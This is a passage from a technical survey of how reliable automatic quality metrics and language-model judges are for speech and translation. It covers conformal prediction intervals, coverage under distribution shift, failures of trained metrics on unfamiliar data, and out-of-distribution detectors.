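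*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the same three judges by taking a weighted average of their lower limits and another of their upper limits, then widening the resulting interval using an additional calibration set. Liu uses the same exchangeability argument to prove that the final interval has the promised coverage.

The table compares Liu's combined intervals with a plain average of the results for the three judges. Each cell gives the average interval width on the five-point scale and the coverage, which has a target of 90 per cent. R2CCP keeps the parts of the scale where a predicted probability density is high enough. CHR searches a predicted histogram for the shortest adequate interval. E-SNLI, one of the reasoning sets, contains explanations of how two sentences are logically related.

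| Method | Summary coherence, average of three judges | Summary coherence, combined | e-SNLI, average of three judges | e-SNLI, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformalised quantile regression | 2.76, 92.6% | 2.75, 92.6% | 3.01, 96.8% | 3.00, 96.7% |
| R2CCP | 2.45, 89.8% | 2.44, 89.8% | 1.73, 85.5% | 1.75, 85.7% |
| CHR | 2.26, 83.7% | 2.24, 83.5% | 1.32, 71.3% | 1.33, 71.4% |

Conformalised quantile regression met the 90 per cent coverage target on every dataset, but on some reasoning sets its intervals were about 3.8 points wide on a scale that spans 4 points. Sheng and colleagues prefer R2CCP for its balance of width and coverage. Its coverage reached or nearly reached 90 per cent on the summaries but not on the reasoning answers. CHR did worst of the three, with 69 per cent coverage on one reasoning set.

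Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning sets were too small for good calibration. A small calibration set makes coverage vary more, but under the theorem the average over many splits shouldn't fall to 70 per cent. A more likely cause is that some methods broke the theorem's conditions, for example by fitting the regression model and measuring its errors on the same items, which would make the intervals too narrow.

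Moving the ends of each interval to the nearest possible rating improved coverage. On e-SNLI with the Qwen judge, this raised one method's coverage from 86 to 96 per cent, but CHR still reached only 79 per cent on the set where its coverage had been lowest with GPT-4o mini. Two methods that used the judge's probabilities for each rating directly, without first fitting them to human ratings, could have very low coverage, and one covered only 14 per cent of the fluency ratings.

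Sheng and colleagues built a human baseline by putting a conformal interval around the rating of one randomly chosen annotator. The judges' intervals were sometimes wider, and therefore less informative. For coherence, the human interval was 2.0 points wide, while R2CCP gave intervals of 2.2 to 2.7 points for the three judges. The comparison favours the human baseline because the target was the average of three annotators' ratings, including the chosen annotator's.

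Liu concludes that combining judges makes the intervals more stable, and points out that the combination avoids the lowest coverage of any single judge, but any average would do that. The combined intervals are almost identical to the average judge's, so a user would gain little by running three models. The 71.4 per cent coverage on e-SNLI is also hard to reconcile with Liu's proof, because the last calibration step should have widened those intervals until coverage reached about 90 per cent. The single-judge results match Sheng and colleagues' to the last digit, although Liu describes a different data split.

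### What the guarantee leaves out

A 90 per cent guarantee applies to the average over all inputs, so coverage can still differ between languages, as Zerva and Martins found. Once the user knows something about a clip, such as that it comes from a good system, its interval may also no longer have a 90 per cent chance of being right. Speech metrics tend to make larger errors on clips from good systems.

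The guarantee also fails for clips selected by their scores. If a developer generates 100 versions of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is more likely than usual to be an overestimate. The selected clip is no longer exchangeable with the calibration clips, which were not selected by score. Training a generator to raise a metric's score can have a similar effect. *Range-GRPO* (2026), which describes a method for training language models on a judge's scores, warns that each update can move the outputs further from the calibration data.

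Coverage can drop sharply when new data differ from the calibration data. Suppose errors on a new type of speech are twice as large as on the 19 calibration clips in the earlier example. The half-width is still 0.90, so the interval covers a clip only if its error before doubling was below 0.45. Eleven of the 19 calibration errors are below 0.45, so coverage falls from 90 per cent to a little under 60.

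Sheng and colleagues measured this effect by calibrating on one summarisation dataset and testing on the other. Before they adjusted the ends of the intervals, only one of 24 combinations of judge, quality and direction of transfer reached 90 per cent coverage. The lowest coverage was 18 per cent, for GPT-4o mini's ratings of whether dialogue summaries were consistent with the source. For this quality, calibrating on news summaries gave intervals 0.54 points wide, while calibrating on dialogue summaries gave intervals 1.84 points wide and 90 per cent coverage. Both datasets contain summaries rated for the same four qualities, so even a modest change of material can push coverage far below the guaranteed level.

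### Weighted and group-wise calibration

Researchers address these limits in two main ways. The first is group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, which calculates a separate threshold for each group. Zerva and Martins did this for language pairs. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) does it for tasks given to models that judge images and text, so easier tasks get narrower intervals and harder tasks get wider ones. The guarantee then holds within each group, even if the proportions of the groups change.

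The developer has to know which group each new item belongs to and have enough ratings from every group. A 90 per cent interval needs at least nine calibration items per group, and many more for coverage to be stable. A new language has no calibration items, and so no threshold. Errors within a group must also stay the same, but they may change if, for example, a new generation of translation systems makes different mistakes.

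Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration items that resemble the new data. The correct weight is the density ratio, which is how common an input is in the new data divided by how common it is in the calibration data. Suppose the four clips with the largest errors in the earlier example are noisy recordings, and the ratio is three times as high for noisy clips as for clean ones. Each noisy clip then counts as much as three clean ones, so the calibration weights total 15 + 12 = 27. A new noisy clip adds a weight of 3, which the method assigns to an infinitely large error. Errors up to the threshold must carry at least 90 per cent of the total weight of 30, which is 27, so the half-width rises from 0.90 to 1.30.

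The ratio depends only on the inputs, so a developer can estimate it from new clips that nobody has rated. But the method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the way people rate a given input stays the same. The weights can't correct for a new listening test in which people give the same clips lower scores, as can happen when the other voices in the test are better.

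The weights also have to be accurate. Wang and Goel (2026) show in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* that coverage can fall well below the target when the ratio has no upper limit or the developer has to learn it from data. The learned ratio may overfit, and a few items with very large weights make the threshold unstable. Wang and Goel cap the weights. To make up for the error this introduces, they aim for slightly higher coverage and estimate the size of the increase from the data.

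*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that very uneven weights reduce the effective number of calibration items. This number is usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If five of 497 clips have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the set is equivalent to only about 19 equally weighted clips.

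| Method | What must stay the same | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | The whole distribution of inputs and ratings | Nothing about the shift, because there must not be one |
| Group-wise | Inputs and ratings within each group | The group of each new item |
| Weighted | How people rate a given input | How much more or less common each kind of input has become |

Some methods try to require less knowledge of the new data. *CS-WCP* (2026), for example, deals with language-model judges when the group proportions in that data are uncertain. It also recommends treating a very large prediction set as an abstention instead of forcing a verdict from it.

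None of these methods can calibrate a metric for a kind of input that is missing from the calibration set. For example, reweighting errors on clean studio speech cannot show how large the errors will be on an unfamiliar accent, so the developer needs human ratings of speech in that accent. Nine rated clips are enough to calculate a 90 per cent interval, but its half-width would be the largest of the nine errors.

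## How trained metrics fail outside their training data

An input is out-of-distribution for a metric if the metric's training data did not represent inputs of that kind. The rated samples matter most, and they are far fewer than the unrated recordings or texts that developers use to pretrain the encoder. For example, an encoder may have processed thousands of hours of Russian speech, but if all the rated clips were in English, the layers that turn the encoder's vectors into a score were not trained on any Russian.

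### New inputs, new standards and new errors

Sometimes only the inputs change. The clips come from a new synthesiser, are in a new language or have a new sampling rate, but listeners would rate each clip as they always have. *WTMOS* (Duman and Dirik, 2026), for example, converts every clip to 16 kHz because its pretrained encoder takes 16 kHz input. Audio at that rate holds no frequencies above 8 kHz. If two 48 kHz recordings differ only above that limit, the predictor receives almost identical inputs and gives them almost identical scores, even if one audibly hisses.

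Rating standards can also change while the clips stay the same. For example, a metric that had learned the original ratings from the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge would typically differ by about 0.77 points from the BVCC listeners' ratings of the same systems. WMT changed its standard more radically when it replaced direct assessment with error annotation.

The samples being scored may also contain a kind of error that the training ratings never covered. Listeners marked down older speech synthesisers for buzzing or sounding robotic. A newer one can produce a clear, natural voice that says the wrong words, and a metric trained on the older ratings may miss this error. A metric for generated human motion would have the same problem if its raters had seen jerky movements and sliding feet but never a smooth movement that ignored the instructions.

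These changes affect squared error and rank correlation differently. A uniform shift in ratings affects squared error but not rank correlation, while an unfamiliar language can worsen both. A new kind of error may not worsen either statistic, because the people rating the new samples may miss the error just as the metric does.

### Why correlations from different datasets are hard to compare

Much of the evidence consists of a high correlation on a familiar dataset and a lower one on an unfamiliar dataset. The metric may be just as accurate on the second. Suppose its score for each clip is the population mean plus an independent error with variance v. Its correlation with the mean rating of k listeners is then

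r = V / √((V + v)(V + σ²/k))

where V is the variance of the population means across the clips in the dataset and σ² is the variance of individual ratings. The table keeps the metric's typical error at 0.5 points and the standard deviation of individual ratings at one point:

| Standard deviation of quality across clips | Listeners per clip | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.77 |
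| 0.4 | 8 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.36 |

A dataset of similar clips can cut the correlation almost in half without any change in the metric's error.

Duman and Dirik trained a predictor on 17 English datasets and tested it on held-out clips from each. Its mean squared error was lowest on SOMOS, at 0.22, but its rank correlation there was only 0.45. On the NISQA corpus, the error was higher, at 0.55, but so was the correlation, at 0.86. SOMOS contains 20,000 clips from similar synthesisers, all trained on the same speech recordings, while NISQA contains phone and internet calls with many kinds of distortion.

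Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing two metrics on the same clips, or by comparing how well a metric agrees with people to how well people agree with each other.

### Speech from other systems and languages

In 2021, Cooper and colleagues also tried their predictors on other listening tests and found that synthesisers missing from the training data were especially hard to score. In the VoiceMOS Challenge 2023, teams predicted ratings in three unfamiliar settings. Their predictions were much better for one of the two sets of French synthetic speech than for the other, and converted singing was easier to predict than the organisers had expected.

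Duman and Dirik measured the effect of familiarity with leave-one-dataset-out tests. They trained a predictor, built on a frozen pretrained encoder, on four datasets and tested it on a fifth. For comparison, they also trained and tested it on a random mixture of all five. They did this for two groups of datasets. The table gives some of the results:

| Dataset | Content | Rank correlation, left out | Rank correlation, mixed in | Squared error, left out | Squared error, mixed in |
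|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 | Converted voices | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| VoiceMOS 2022 (BVCC) | Synthetic and converted voices | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| VoiceMOS 2023 | Converted singing | 0.34 | 0.65 | 2.53 | 0.53 |
| CHiME-7 | Conversations in noisy homes | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| TCD-VoIP | Internet calls | 0.38 | 0.63 | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| TTSDS2 | Recent synthetic speech | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

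Both correlations in each row of the table come from the same dataset, so differences in range or rating noise can't explain much of the gap. But the design probably exaggerates the loss in correlation for a published metric. Random mixing can put clips from the same systems and listeners in both the training and the test set. The last three datasets in the table also come from a group of datasets with at most 700 clips each, so the predictor was trained on at most about 2,000 clips.

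The correlation for the Voice Conversion Challenge 2020 did not fall, probably because the training data still included BVCC, which contains clips from the same competition.

A predictor can rank singing clips better than another predictor does and still have larger errors in its scores. When Duman and Dirik left the 2023 singing data out of training, the predictor was typically wrong by 1.6 points on those clips, even though the training data still included other singing from the 2024 challenge. A second predictor, based on a network designed for video, had only about half the squared error (1.32) but a worse rank correlation (0.21). Much of the first predictor's error therefore probably came from scoring the singing clips as a group too high or too low.

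Duman and Dirik also tested whether fine-tuning the encoder helps. With the 17 English datasets, fine-tuning reduced the squared error on familiar data from 0.45 to 0.24. But it raised the error from 0.36 to 0.45 on the test set from URGENT 2024, a competition for software that removes noise and other distortions from speech. The rank correlation on that test set stayed at 0.71. A developer who checked only familiar data would have chosen the fine-tuned model, which had the larger error on new data.

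In *ProxyMOS*, Trokunov, Borodin and colleagues (2026) ran eight public predictors on the URGENT data and on 4,355 Russian clips, most of them from speech synthesisers and audio codecs. WhiSQA had the highest rank correlation on the English URGENT clips, 0.773, but only 0.466 on the Russian ones. Distill-MOS fell less, from 0.748 to 0.613, and was the best of the eight on the Russian clips.

The language, the kind of processing and the rating scale (0 to 5 for the Russian clips) all changed together, so the drop can't be attributed to Russian alone. Rating noise may account for some of it. The Russian clips had a median of three ratings each, and if individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, even a perfect metric would reach a correlation of only about 0.86. But quality also varied more among the Russian clips, which should have raised the correlation. The standard deviation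 of their ratings was 1.14, compared with about 0.76 for URGENT, judging from the reported errors.

The reversal between WhiSQA and Distill-MOS is better evidence of a real failure. The metric that did better on URGENT did clearly worse than the other on the Russian data. Within each dataset, both metrics scored the same clips and were compared with the same listeners' ratings, so noise or range can't easily explain the reversal.

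Averaging several predictors did not solve the problem. The best pair reached 0.617 on the Russian clips, but the average of all five that Trokunov and colleagues tried reached only 0.510. A small network that weighted the predictors differently for each clip reached 0.636. They then trained a single new predictor to reproduce these weighted scores on 807,000 unrated clips. It also reached 0.636 for individual clips, and 0.951 for the average scores of the 38 systems and other conditions. Its scores were still compressed toward the middle of the scale. It gave natural recordings an average of 3.99 where listeners gave 4.45, and the worst family of synthesisers 2.69 where listeners gave 1.91. A cut-off based on its scores could therefore accept poor clips even though it ranks systems well.

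Metrics for singing seem to transfer poorly to speech. Duman and Dirik found that SingMOS, a predictor trained on ratings of singing, had an average rank correlation of about zero on English speech datasets. However, the correlation was 0.60 on URGENT, so a metric can do well on material far from its training data.

### DNSMOS and synthetic voices

Measurements broadly support Yang and colleagues' objection to using DNSMOS, Microsoft's metric for noise-removal software, on synthetic voices, but some are hard to trust.

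Trokunov and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.056 between DNSMOS and listeners' ratings on the Russian clips, but they also found −0.041 on URGENT, the kind of material Microsoft designed DNSMOS for. The correlation for NISQA, a predictor trained on distorted calls, was also near zero on URGENT. Duman and Dirik report higher correlations on URGENT 2024, 0.63 for DNSMOS and 0.71 for NISQA. However, they used ARECHO, a model that estimates the scores many metrics would give, instead of running either metric directly.

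Results from the next edition of the competition also cast doubt on the near-zero figure. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for 12 of the 22 entries in the main track. Across those 12, the rankings by DNSMOS and by listeners correlate at about 0.58. Trokunov and colleagues may therefore have run DNSMOS incorrectly, in which case their Russian result is weak evidence about the metric.

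ARECHO's estimates provide better evidence of a mismatch. For DNSMOS, they give rank correlations of −0.05 on SOMOS, 0.10 on TTSDS2 and 0.43 on BVCC, all of which consist mainly of synthetic or converted speech. SOMOS has a narrow range, which can lower correlations, but UTMOS still reached 0.33 on the same clips. No metric in the comparison exceeded 0.21 on TTSDS2. DNSMOS may do better on BVCC because some of the older systems in that dataset produce audible distortion, which a metric for noisy speech can detect. DNSMOS seems least useful for telling good synthetic voices apart, which is what developers of new synthesisers usually need to do.

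DNSMOS is an imperfect filter even for finding noisy recordings. Saijo and colleagues cleaned the competition's training data with DNSMOS and a program that removes recordings without speech, but many of the remaining samples had audible background noise.

### Fluent gibberish

Some generators produce excellent-sounding speech that has no meaning. In *Are These Even Words?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) made such clips with a model that received a description of a speaker's voice but no information about what to say. They compared the clips with real recordings of talks and found that scores from Distill-MOS and UTMOSv2 did not separate the gibberish from the real speech.

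Another test used software that produces speech from silent video of a person's lips. When the lips are hard to read, this software may invent sounds. Ten people transcribed 125 clips of the generated speech, with two transcriptions per clip. The share of words they got wrong had a correlation of 0.012 with Distill-MOS scores and 0.150 with UTMOSv2 scores.

Distill-MOS scores do reflect a loss of intelligibility when noise causes it. Their correlation with the error rate of an automatic transcription of speech sounds was 0.772 on recordings with added background noise, but 0.306 on the lip-reading output. Noise lowers sound quality and intelligibility together, so a metric trained on quality can appear to measure both until it is applied to generated speech in which the two vary separately.

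De Oliveira and colleagues got better results with a simple alternative. They transcribed each clip with a speech recogniser and used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how improbable the text was. This improbability score had a correlation of 0.593 with listeners' word errors. With a more capable recogniser, the correlation fell to 0.496, probably because the recogniser turned unclear sounds into plausible sentences.

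It is less clear whether the two metrics failed at their own task, because de Oliveira and colleagues didn't ask listeners to rate the quality of the gibberish. People might have rated it highly too. Something similar happened in the 2025 URGENT competition, where an entry that used a purely generative model came first of 22 on DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS, and also on listeners' MOS. But it came 21st on character accuracy and last on similarity to the original speaker. A speech recogniser got 67.9 per cent of characters right from the entry's output and 73.4 per cent from the unprocessed noisy recordings, so the enhanced speech had lost content.

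Listeners in this kind of test rate a clip on its own, without hearing the original. They can hear that a voice is clear but may have no way of knowing that it has changed or is saying different words. The metrics correctly predicted that people would like this system best. An uncertainty estimate for MOS would not have warned anyone either, because the problem is in what the rating measures. (The listening test used only English, while the automatic scores covered several languages, so the two sets of results don't describe exactly the same clips.)

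### Biomedical and chemical translations

In 2022, the organisers of WMT's metrics task described trained metrics as robust to different domains. But the training and test data both came from WMT, which often uses the same domains, such as news, from year to year. To check the claim, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, collected about 25,000 MQM judgements of biomedical translations, covering 11 language pairs and 21 translation systems.

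These translations differ from WMT's in ways that affect correlation. In the biomedical data, 72 per cent of segments had no errors, compared with 45 per cent in WMT. Of the errors in the biomedical data, 52 per cent were major or critical, compared with 26 per cent in WMT. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured how much better each trained metric did than a baseline, instead of comparing raw correlations. The baseline was the average result of three metrics that only compare the translation's wording with the reference.

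The advantage of trained metrics such as COMET was much smaller on biomedical text than on WMT data, and sometimes negative. Metrics that use a pretrained model without learning from ratings, such as BERTScore, did not show the same gap. Prompted language models did, but their developers hadn't disclosed the training data, so the cause is unclear.

This method assumes that a change of subject doesn't affect the baseline, as Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge. That may not hold, because they commissioned new reference translations and had a second group of linguists check them. Metrics that count matching words depend heavily on good references, so part of the narrower gap may come from a stronger baseline. COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text in absolute terms. Someone choosing one metric for medical translations would still choose it, but shouldn't expect it to beat simpler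 metrics by as much as it does on news.

Zouhar and colleagues tested two ways of adapting COMET to biomedical text. Extra pretraining of its encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, on biomedical text improved BERTScore, which can use the same encoder, but did not improve COMET. Adding biomedical ratings to COMET's training data raised its Kendall correlation from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000, so the first thousand provided more than half of the improvement. The missing ratings evidently mattered more than the unfamiliar vocabulary.

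The comparison between WMT and biomedical data still involves different translation systems and annotators. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the same within each of three language pairs. Annotators marked errors in the output of six systems on news, which most metrics were trained on, and on two technical subjects outside their training data. The dataset has 18,800 annotations.

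Most of the metrics' apparent robustness to the change of subject disappeared when Schmidt and colleagues accounted for how much the annotators disagreed with each other. Before that, the metrics' agreement with people on individual segments had reached 0.69. On the chemical texts, metrics agreed with people at 0.78 to 0.83, compared with 0.96 between people.

Suppose a metric's agreement with annotators is 0.65 on both news and chemistry, while annotators agree with each other at 0.70 on news and 0.90 on chemistry. The metric is almost as good as a person on news and much worse on chemistry, but the two 0.65 scores alone don't show this. Schmidt and colleagues recommend reporting agreement between annotators alongside the metric's agreement with them. This requires at least two annotators per segment, which makes the test more expensive.

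Trained metrics can also reverse human rankings on material unlike their training data. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) reports that three reference-free metrics gave higher scores to literal renderings of Russian memes, roughly the opposite of the human ranking.

### Empty, broken and wrong-language translations

Metric developers mostly test their work on good translation systems, because those are the ones that enter WMT. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested metrics on much worse output, mainly for Japanese to Chinese. Some of it came from copies of a translation model saved early in training, when the model still generated repetitive nonsense.

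MetricX-25, a metric trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023, and COMETKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET, had some difficulty ranking the worst translation systems tested. UvA-MT, which scores a translation by the probability that a language model assigns to its words, rated the worst system about as highly as good WMT entries. A developer who used such a metric to guide training could get misleading scores in the early stages, when most of the output is poor.

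Knowles and colleagues also gave the metrics empty translations of real Japanese text. A metric that counts matching words scores these as zero, but MetricX-25 gave them scores around the middle of its range for real WMT entries. In the opposite test, the source was empty and the "translation" was a passage of real text. Polycand-2, which is based on COMET, gave some long passages scores near the middle of its range. Translation systems rarely produce empty translations or receive empty sources, so the ratings used for training probably include few such cases.

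For the wrong-language test, each metric scored two versions of 18 segments that should have been in Chinese. One was entirely in English and the other mixed English with Chinese:

| Metric | Higher score for English only | Higher score for mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 17 | 1 |
| UvA-MT | 17 | 1 |
| MetricX-25 | 16 | 2 |
| Polycand-2 | 1 | 17 |
| mr7.2.1 (a prompted language model) | 0 | 18 |

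A multilingual encoder gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, whatever language they are in. If the metric doesn't account for the requested language, it can score a faithful English sentence as a good translation into Chinese. MetricX-25 made this mistake even though it had a Chinese reference. The other reference-based metrics that Knowles and colleagues tested preferred the mixed text every time, but the test was easy for them because the mixed text shared words with the reference.

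Eighteen segments are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. Knowles and colleagues say the right score for mixed-language text depends on who will read it, but most readers who need Chinese would get more from a half-Chinese sentence than from an English one.

These failures are easier to prevent than most. A program can check for empty text and identify the language before the metric runs. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* proposed language identification for this purpose. Knowles and colleagues ask developers to test new metrics on poor translations before release, or to state that they haven't.

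## Why a metric cannot easily detect unfamiliar inputs

Developers who anticipate that a metric might score an English sentence as a Chinese translation can add a language identifier to prevent it. A general detector has to flag kinds of input that nobody has listed. It calculates a novelty score for each input and flags those above a threshold. Developers can set the threshold using familiar data, for example at a value that only 5 per cent of familiar inputs exceed. This fixes the false alarm rate, but the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector will catch depends on data the developers don't have.

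### Three kinds of detector

Detectors for trained metrics mostly measure disagreement, either between repeated dropout passes or between the members of an ensemble. Training pushes the networks toward the same scores on clips similar to the rated ones, but not on other clips. The method assumes that the scores will differ on clips where training has not pushed them together.

Another type of detector measures how far an input lies from the training examples in the encoder's feature space. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If z is the input's vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training vectors, then

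d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

When the features are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance, d², is found by dividing each feature's deviation from its mean by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. A deviation of 1 adds 1 to d² if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but 100 if it is 0.1. The method relies on the encoder giving unfamiliar inputs noticeably different vectors.

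A developer can also fit a probability model p(x) to the training inputs and use −log p(x) as the novelty score. This assumes that the model is accurate and that unfamiliar inputs are improbable under it. Valdenegro-Toro describes it as the best method in theory, but estimating the density of complex data is hard. Such models sometimes give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones. For example, if a clip has 1,000 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution, the most likely clip has a zero for every feature. Real clips are typically at a distance of about 32 from that point and almost never come near it. An input can therefore have a high likelihood and still be unlike anything in the training data.

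One correction is to fit a second model p₀(x) to what familiar and unfamiliar inputs have in common, called the background, and to use the log-likelihood ratio log p(x) − log p₀(x). The developer then has to work out what counts as background.

According to Valdenegro-Toro, a classifier trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs tends to work on the kinds of input in its training set and fail on others, so this approach is advisable only when developers know what kinds to expect.

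### Detection tests on two metrics

Wang and colleagues trained their speech predictor on BVCC, then mixed BVCC's test clips with clips from each of three other datasets. Their novelty score was the variance of the predicted log σ² over 25 dropout passes. The AUC is the chance that an unfamiliar clip has a higher novelty score than a familiar one. It was 0.641 for Mandarin synthetic speech, 0.646 for English converted voices and 0.768 for noisy and enhanced speech.

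If novelty scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with 5 per cent false alarms catches this share of the unfamiliar clips:

Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645)

For 20 per cent false alarms, 0.842 replaces 1.645.

| Unfamiliar clips | AUC | Caught with 5% false alarms | Caught with 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin synthetic speech, Blizzard Challenge 2019 | 0.641 | 13% | 37% |
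| English converted voices, Voice Conversion Challenge 2018 | 0.646 | 13% | 38% |
| Noisy and enhanced speech, TMHINT-QI-II | 0.768 | 27% | 58% |

With the stricter threshold, the detector would miss about seven in eight of the Mandarin synthetic clips. To catch nine in ten of the noisy clips, it would also have to flag about 60 per cent of the familiar ones.

The AUC was no higher for Mandarin than for the English converted voices, although BVCC is entirely in English and overlaps slightly with the 2018 challenge. The results may also slightly overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues preferred the variance of log σ² to the variance of the score after comparing both on these same three datasets. They didn't report how accurate the scores were on the unfamiliar clips, so the test measures only how well the detector recognises clips from another dataset.

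Zerva and colleagues ran a similar test on translation. They fine-tuned versions of COMET on ratings of news and compared their average uncertainty on news and on TED talks for three language pairs. The uncertainty should have been higher on the talks. With dropout, it was lower on the talks for all three pairs, and with an ensemble it was lower for English to Russian. Heteroscedastic regression, which learns to predict the variance, gave about the same uncertainty on news and talks. Only direct error prediction, which uses a second model to predict the metric's error, gave higher uncertainty on the talks, and only for English to German and English to Russian.

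Zerva and colleagues conclude that disagreement between models is a poor measure of model uncertainty, but it isn't clear that COMET did worse on the talks. With dropout, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.54 on the talks and 0.39 on news for English to German, and at 0.43 and 0.38 for English to Russian. The correlation was lower on the talks only for Chinese to English, at 0.45 against 0.59. Correlations from different datasets are hard to compare, but there is no sign here of larger errors on the talks for the first two pairs. A fall in uncertainty for those pairs may therefore have been correct, and the rise from direct error prediction may have been a false alarm.

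The ensemble also ranked errors better within the talks than within news. For English to German, its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.371 with the actual error on the talks and 0.075 on news. A method can therefore fail to recognise a new dataset and still help to find the least accurate scores in it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong scores

Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some bad scores and flag some acceptable ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips are unfamiliar, and the metric is badly wrong on 40 per cent of those and 15 per cent of the rest. It then gives 40 bad scores on unfamiliar clips and 135 on familiar ones. A detector that flagged exactly the 100 unfamiliar clips would catch 40 of the 175 bad scores, or 23 per cent, and 60 of its flags would be on clips with acceptable scores.

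A metric can work on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. SingMOS was trained on ratings of singing, yet it ranked clips from a speech enhancement competition fairly well. The clip that four listeners rated 1 and four rated 5 could come from the middle of the training distribution, but any single score for it would be far from what most listeners thought.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a related objection to detectors that use a classifier's uncertainty. A classifier may be uncertain when a familiar image could belong to either of two known classes, and a network that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them. Valdenegro-Toro gives an example from one of the easiest tests in the field, in which a network trained on handwritten digits was used to detect pictures of clothing.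 The AUC was 0.97, but the network still had very low uncertainty for some clothes and high uncertainty for some badly written digits.

### Models that agree on a wrong score

Disagreement between models can reveal only the part of their error that differs. Suppose each model's error on a clip is b + e, where b is the same for all of them and e is independent with variance s². The average of M models then has an expected squared error of b² + s²/M, but the variance between the models estimates only s². With b = 1, s = 0.1 and five models, the expected squared error is about 1.0 and the variance about 0.01. Adding more models doesn't help, because b stays the same.

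Models that share an encoder and a set of ratings could easily have a large b, as in the earlier example of the unfamiliar accent. Metrics with different designs can also make the same mistake. In Knowles and colleagues' wrong-language test, a monitor comparing the preferences of COMETKiwi, UvA-MT and MetricX-25 would have found almost complete agreement on the wrong answer.

The paper on *DNSMOS-C*, a 2026 speech metric, suggests using the metric's predicted variance to assess its confidence. But that variance is learned from data, so for a new kind of clip it is an extrapolation, just like the score. Suppose the metric learned from its training clips that ratings are unpredictable for buzzing voices and predictable for clean ones. It would then predict a low variance for a clean voice that stresses every word wrongly, no matter how much it overrated that voice.

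*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) tested common uncertainty methods on eight image regression datasets. All the methods were well calibrated when the test data resembled the training data, but they became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets. Methods that used novelty scores did relatively well, though they were still far from reliable. Novelty detection therefore has some use, and it may complement a learned variance.

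### Poor speech also looks unfamiliar

Encoders such as wav2vec learn mostly from ordinary recordings of people talking. Distorted speech is unusual by that standard, whether or not a metric's training set contained plenty of it. Ravuri, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Predictor*, used this fact to predict quality without any ratings. For each short window of audio, wav2vec assigns probabilities to a set of possible sound codes. They calculated the entropy of those probabilities,

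H = −Σ p log p

and averaged it over the clip. If there are three codes with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39. If all three are equally likely, it is 1.10. High entropy means that the model can't predict the sound well, and Ravuri and colleagues expected this to go with low quality.

On the English clips of the 2022 VoiceMOS Challenge, entropy had a rank correlation of about −0.70 with human ratings, while a predictor trained on ratings reached 0.92. On Chinese and French speech and English singing, the correlation for wav2vec was weaker, with a magnitude between 0.17 and 0.41. Ravuri and colleagues then continued wav2vec's pretraining on good-quality audio of each kind, still without ratings. The magnitude rose above 0.70 for the Chinese and French speech and to about 0.50 for singing.

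The uncertainty probably has two causes, speech quality and unfamiliar sounds. On English speech, most of the variation comes from quality. In another language, unfamiliar sounds add uncertainty that obscures differences in quality until the model has been trained on enough of that language. High uncertainty alone therefore doesn't distinguish a poor-quality clip from an unfamiliar one.

Confusion between unfamiliarity and low quality affects how to read Wang and colleagues' results. Two of their three unfamiliar datasets are in Mandarin, and of those two, the AUC was much higher for the one with noisy and enhanced speech. They also added noise to BVCC's own test clips and found that the novelty score rose with the amount of noise, which they took as evidence that the score is sensitive to unfamiliar data. But noise makes a clip both less familiar and worse, so a score that detected low quality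 instead would have passed the same test.

A detector that mainly finds low quality could flag the clips with the more accurate scores, because speech metrics tend to make smaller errors on poor systems. Developers can check for this by comparing familiar and unfamiliar clips with similar listener ratings. If the detector's AUC drops to about 0.5 within each range of ratings, it was responding to quality rather than unfamiliarity.

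### Outputs that no rater has scored

Generators improve after a metric's training data are complete, so the newest systems produce speech and translations of a kind no rater had scored. These outputs may be hard to detect as unfamiliar because they are good. BVCC includes natural recordings, and a very realistic synthetic voice will probably have a vector close to theirs. The detector would treat that voice as familiar even if the voice had a new fault, such as a misplaced pause or the wrong emphasis.

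Human translations offer a partial test of how translation metrics handle unfamiliar inputs, because the metrics have learned mainly from ratings of machine output. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat human translations as unfamiliar for this reason in *Test-time Adaptation for Machine Translation Evaluation by Uncertainty Minimization*. When they included human translations among the systems to be ranked, the correlation between COMET's system scores and human ratings fell from 0.82 to 0.58 for English to German and from 0.51 to 0.26 for Chinese to English.

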